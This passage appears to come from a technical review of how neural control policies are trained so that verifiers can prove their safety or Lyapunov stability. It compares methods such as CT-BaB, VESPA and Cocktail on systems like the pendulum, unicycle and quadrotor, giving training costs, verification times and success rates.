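The DDPG policies also failed in simulation, so this result is less direct evidence for verifying during training than it appears. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard system with two state variables, DDPG's policy reached the goal from only 79.2 per cent of 500 random starting states. On a cruise-control task the figure was 99.8 per cent. No sound verifier could have proved that these policies always succeed. The controllers also differed in form. On cruise control, the policy trained with the verifier was a linear formula with two coefficients, while DDPG's was a network with ten hidden units.

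Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, avoid the nudging by using linear bound propagation, which is differentiable. They call the verification "relaxed" because the bounds are fast to compute but loose. Their training penalises distance from the goal, overlap with obstacles and the volume of the bounds, all calculated from the verifier's output, and uses no reward.

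The volume penalty was tested on two policies for a unicycle, a simple vehicle with a position and a heading. One policy was trained with a penalty weight of 4 and the other with 0.05, and the same tool was used to verify both after training. Their sampled trajectories were almost identical, but the bounds were much tighter for the policy with the heavier penalty, so policies that behave alike can differ greatly in how easy they are to verify.

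The evidence is a plot of two policies, with no volumes given. Chaudhury and colleagues call the lightly penalised policy "verification-unaware", although its other penalties also came from the verifier's bounds. They did not verify a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show how such a policy would have done.

Their experiments concern reaching goals and avoiding obstacles. In one, an extra penalty produced a set around the goal, about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, that the unicycle never leaves. This keeps the unicycle near the goal but doesn't prove that it converges to it.

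A verifier can also supply training data. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) train decision trees directly with PPO instead of copying a trained network. When the verifier finds reachable states that violate a safety limit, they trace those states back several steps and start half of the new training episodes from the earlier states. On the cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps verified as safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a required 200.

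When König and colleagues ran the same loop without the counterexamples, it took ten rounds to reach what the full method reached in two, which is good evidence that the counterexamples helped beyond the effect of extra training. They argue that reward is a poor guide to safety, because one tree with a nearly maximal reward passed the verifier's check for only 27 steps. However, the verifier overestimates the reachable set, so a failed check does not prove that the tree is unsafe. The guarantee also covers only a limited number of steps, so it is weaker than a guarantee of stability.

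### Certified training with branch-and-bound

CT-BaB, a method by Shi and colleagues, applies the idea to Lyapunov stability by training on the verifier's bounds. Training on individual counterexamples can produce a policy and Lyapunov function V that satisfy the decrease condition at every state, but with bounds too loose for a verifier to prove it.

It measures the violation at a state x by the smaller of two numbers:

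- ρ − V(x), which is zero or negative outside the intended region;
- the amount by which V fails to fall as required, plus the amount by which the next state leaves the box B.

The violation is zero or negative exactly when x satisfies the condition that α,β-CROWN checks. Training then proceeds as follows.

1. Divide B into a grid of smaller boxes, 46,336 of them for the planar quadrotor.
2. Use linear bound propagation to compute an upper limit on the violation in each box.
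3. Adjust the policy and V together by gradient descent to lower these limits. A small extra term penalises the worst individual states that a gradient search finds, and another keeps the region from shrinking to nothing.
4. After each pass through the data, cut every box that still fails in two, along whichever coordinate gives the lowest loss.
5. Repeat until nearly all the boxes pass, then give them to α,β-CROWN, which splits the remaining ones further.

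For the quadrotor, training ended with 29 million boxes, of which 95.6 per cent passed without further splitting. The final check examined another 154 million boxes.

The table compares CT-BaB with the method from *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, which trains on counterexamples. Each entry gives the older method's time first.

| System | Training | Verification | Total | Growth in region |
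|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.4 → 1.7 min | 33 → 1.8 s | 8.9 → 1.7 min | 2.1 times |
| Pendulum, only angle observed | 7.3 → 11.8 min | 94 → 5.3 s | 8.8 → 11.9 min | 2.0 times |
| Path tracking | 12.4 → 3.3 min | 39 → 3.0 s | 13.1 → 3.4 min | 1.1 times |
| Planar quadrotor | 8.1 min → 1.5 h | 1.1 h → 49 s | 1.24 → 1.51 h | 16 times |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 7.5 min → 2.0 h | 8.9 → 0.8 h | 9.0 → 2.8 h | 164 times |

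Verification was faster on every system, with networks of the same size. Part of the gain comes from reusing the training boxes. When α,β-CROWN started from the undivided box instead, verifying the planar quadrotor took 144 seconds, still far less than 1.1 hours, but verification of the lidar version did not finish within 12 hours.

It is harder to say why the regions grew. One method trains on bounds and the other on counterexamples, but they also use different loss terms to encourage a large region, and Shi and colleagues do not report a run that changes only one of these. The comparison favours training on bounds, but because both methods train the policy together with V, it does not test whether a finished reinforcement-learned policy needed retraining.

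### Smaller networks and gentler slopes

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) ran the clearest test of steepness in *Cocktail*. They used reinforcement learning to combine two existing controllers, then trained two networks to copy the combination. One was a plain copy. For the other, they perturbed the training states and penalised large weights, both of which tend to lower the network's Lipschitz constant. The table lists the plain copy first. Success rates are the percentage of 500 random starting states from which the system stayed safe.

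| System | Lipschitz bound | Success rate | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 20.5 → 7.6 | 98.4 → 98.8% | 94.6 → 86.2 |
| Three-variable system | 12.1 → 7.1 | 97.6 → 99.0% | 12.3 → 11.8 |
| Cart-pole | 126.1 → 72.5 | 99.0 → 98.6% | 29.0 → 27.7 |

For the oscillator, computing a set of states that the system never leaves took about 32 minutes with the gentler copy and 11 hours with the plain one. For the three-variable system, the verifier finished 15 steps within minutes for the gentler copy but crashed after 12 steps for the plain one.

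The verifier replaces the network with polynomials and treats the approximation error as a disturbance. A steeper network needs smaller cells or higher-degree polynomials to keep that error low. If the error in a cell is proportional to the slope times the cell's width, the less steep copy of the oscillator's network needs about one-seventh as many cells. The measured saving was about twentyfold, perhaps because the polynomials were also simpler.

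The gentler copies performed about as well as the plain ones. They did worse only on the cart-pole, where they succeeded from two fewer of the 500 starting states, and *Cocktail* reports no formal verification for that system. It also reports no repeated training runs, and its proofs concern safety rather than stability. The plotted trajectories from the oscillator's certified set settle near (0.5, 0), so the set is safe but the origin does not attract all of it.

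The Lipschitz penalty on the frozen PPO policies of Žikelić and colleagues has no comparison of this kind behind it.

A limit on steepness can also rule out every stabilising policy. For the plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), a policy that outputs zero at the origin and has a Lipschitz constant L below 1 produces an action of magnitude at most L|x|. The next state is therefore at least (2 − L)|x| from the origin, which is farther away than before.

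*Verification in the Loop* reports a practical version of this problem in a cruise-control task, where the car must brake and then accelerate, which requires a steep policy. With a neural network, the verifier's bounds became so loose that small changes to the weights could leave the reachable set unchanged, and training failed. The workaround used a network for the braking and a linear controller for the rest.

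A simpler policy is not always easier to verify. Chaudhury and colleagues trained two policies for the unicycle with the same kind of loss: a linear policy with a constant offset and a network with three hidden layers. Sampled trajectories of both policies avoided the obstacles, but the bounds for the linear policy overlapped an obstacle, while those for the network did not.

### What the changes cost

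Bastani and colleagues measured lost reward on a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah. Their decision tree scored 4,014, about 4 per cent less than the 4,189 scored by the PPO network it copied. They did not verify this tree, which had 9,757 nodes. The methods of Shi and colleagues and of Chaudhury and colleagues use no task reward, so their experiments cannot show how much switching from reinforcement learning to these methods would reduce performance.

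CT-BaB took 11 times as long to train as the competing method on the planar quadrotor, and faster verification did not quite make up for the extra time. On the lidar version, CT-BaB saved more than six hours in total. In *Verification in the Loop*, each update for the oscillator took 86 to 115 seconds, so a network with two hidden units needed well over an hour for the reported 40 to 55 updates. Differentiable bounds shorten training. When Chaudhury and colleagues reran the oscillator task, training took 45 seconds with their method and 188 with the older one.

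All the methods that run a verifier during training need the equations of motion, whereas PPO and DDPG can learn from a simulator alone. Bastani and colleagues reply that a stability proof needs a model anyway, which is a fair answer for anyone who already intends to seek a proof. But training through the model also makes the policy depend on it, so a mistake in the equations could produce a worse controller as well as an irrelevant proof.

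### Better verifiers and looser conditions

If a policy is stable and only the proof is missing, a better verifier might make retraining unnecessary. *Hyperlyve* supports this view. Its method takes a fixed closed loop and learns a piecewise-linear Lyapunov function V. The gradient of V is constant on each piece, so the verifier only has to bound the closed-loop dynamics there. The method lists the pieces more than 150 times faster than competing tools and proves stability for systems that leading verifiers cannot currently handle.

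That method would still exclude many reinforcement-learned policies because it assumes that the closed loop is continuously differentiable and has its only equilibrium exactly at the origin. ReLU policies generally violate the first assumption, and policies that settle slightly off target violate the second. Large policies also remain hard to bound within each piece. *Hyperlyve* proves that checking this kind of V is co-NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every instance is unlikely to exist.

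Loosening the certificate conditions can also help without any change to the policy, as Long and colleagues' sampled checks of a PPO pendulum policy suggest. Žikelić and colleagues' formal results for frozen policies are evidence that retraining is sometimes unnecessary, at least on an easy system and after training with a smoothness penalty.

Verifier competitions do not yet show how well improved tools could handle policies that were not trained for verification. Ladner and colleagues include a Lyapunov benchmark in the 2026 contest, but its controllers and Lyapunov functions come from CT-BaB, Shi and colleagues' method for training networks to be easy to verify. The benchmark also replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network.
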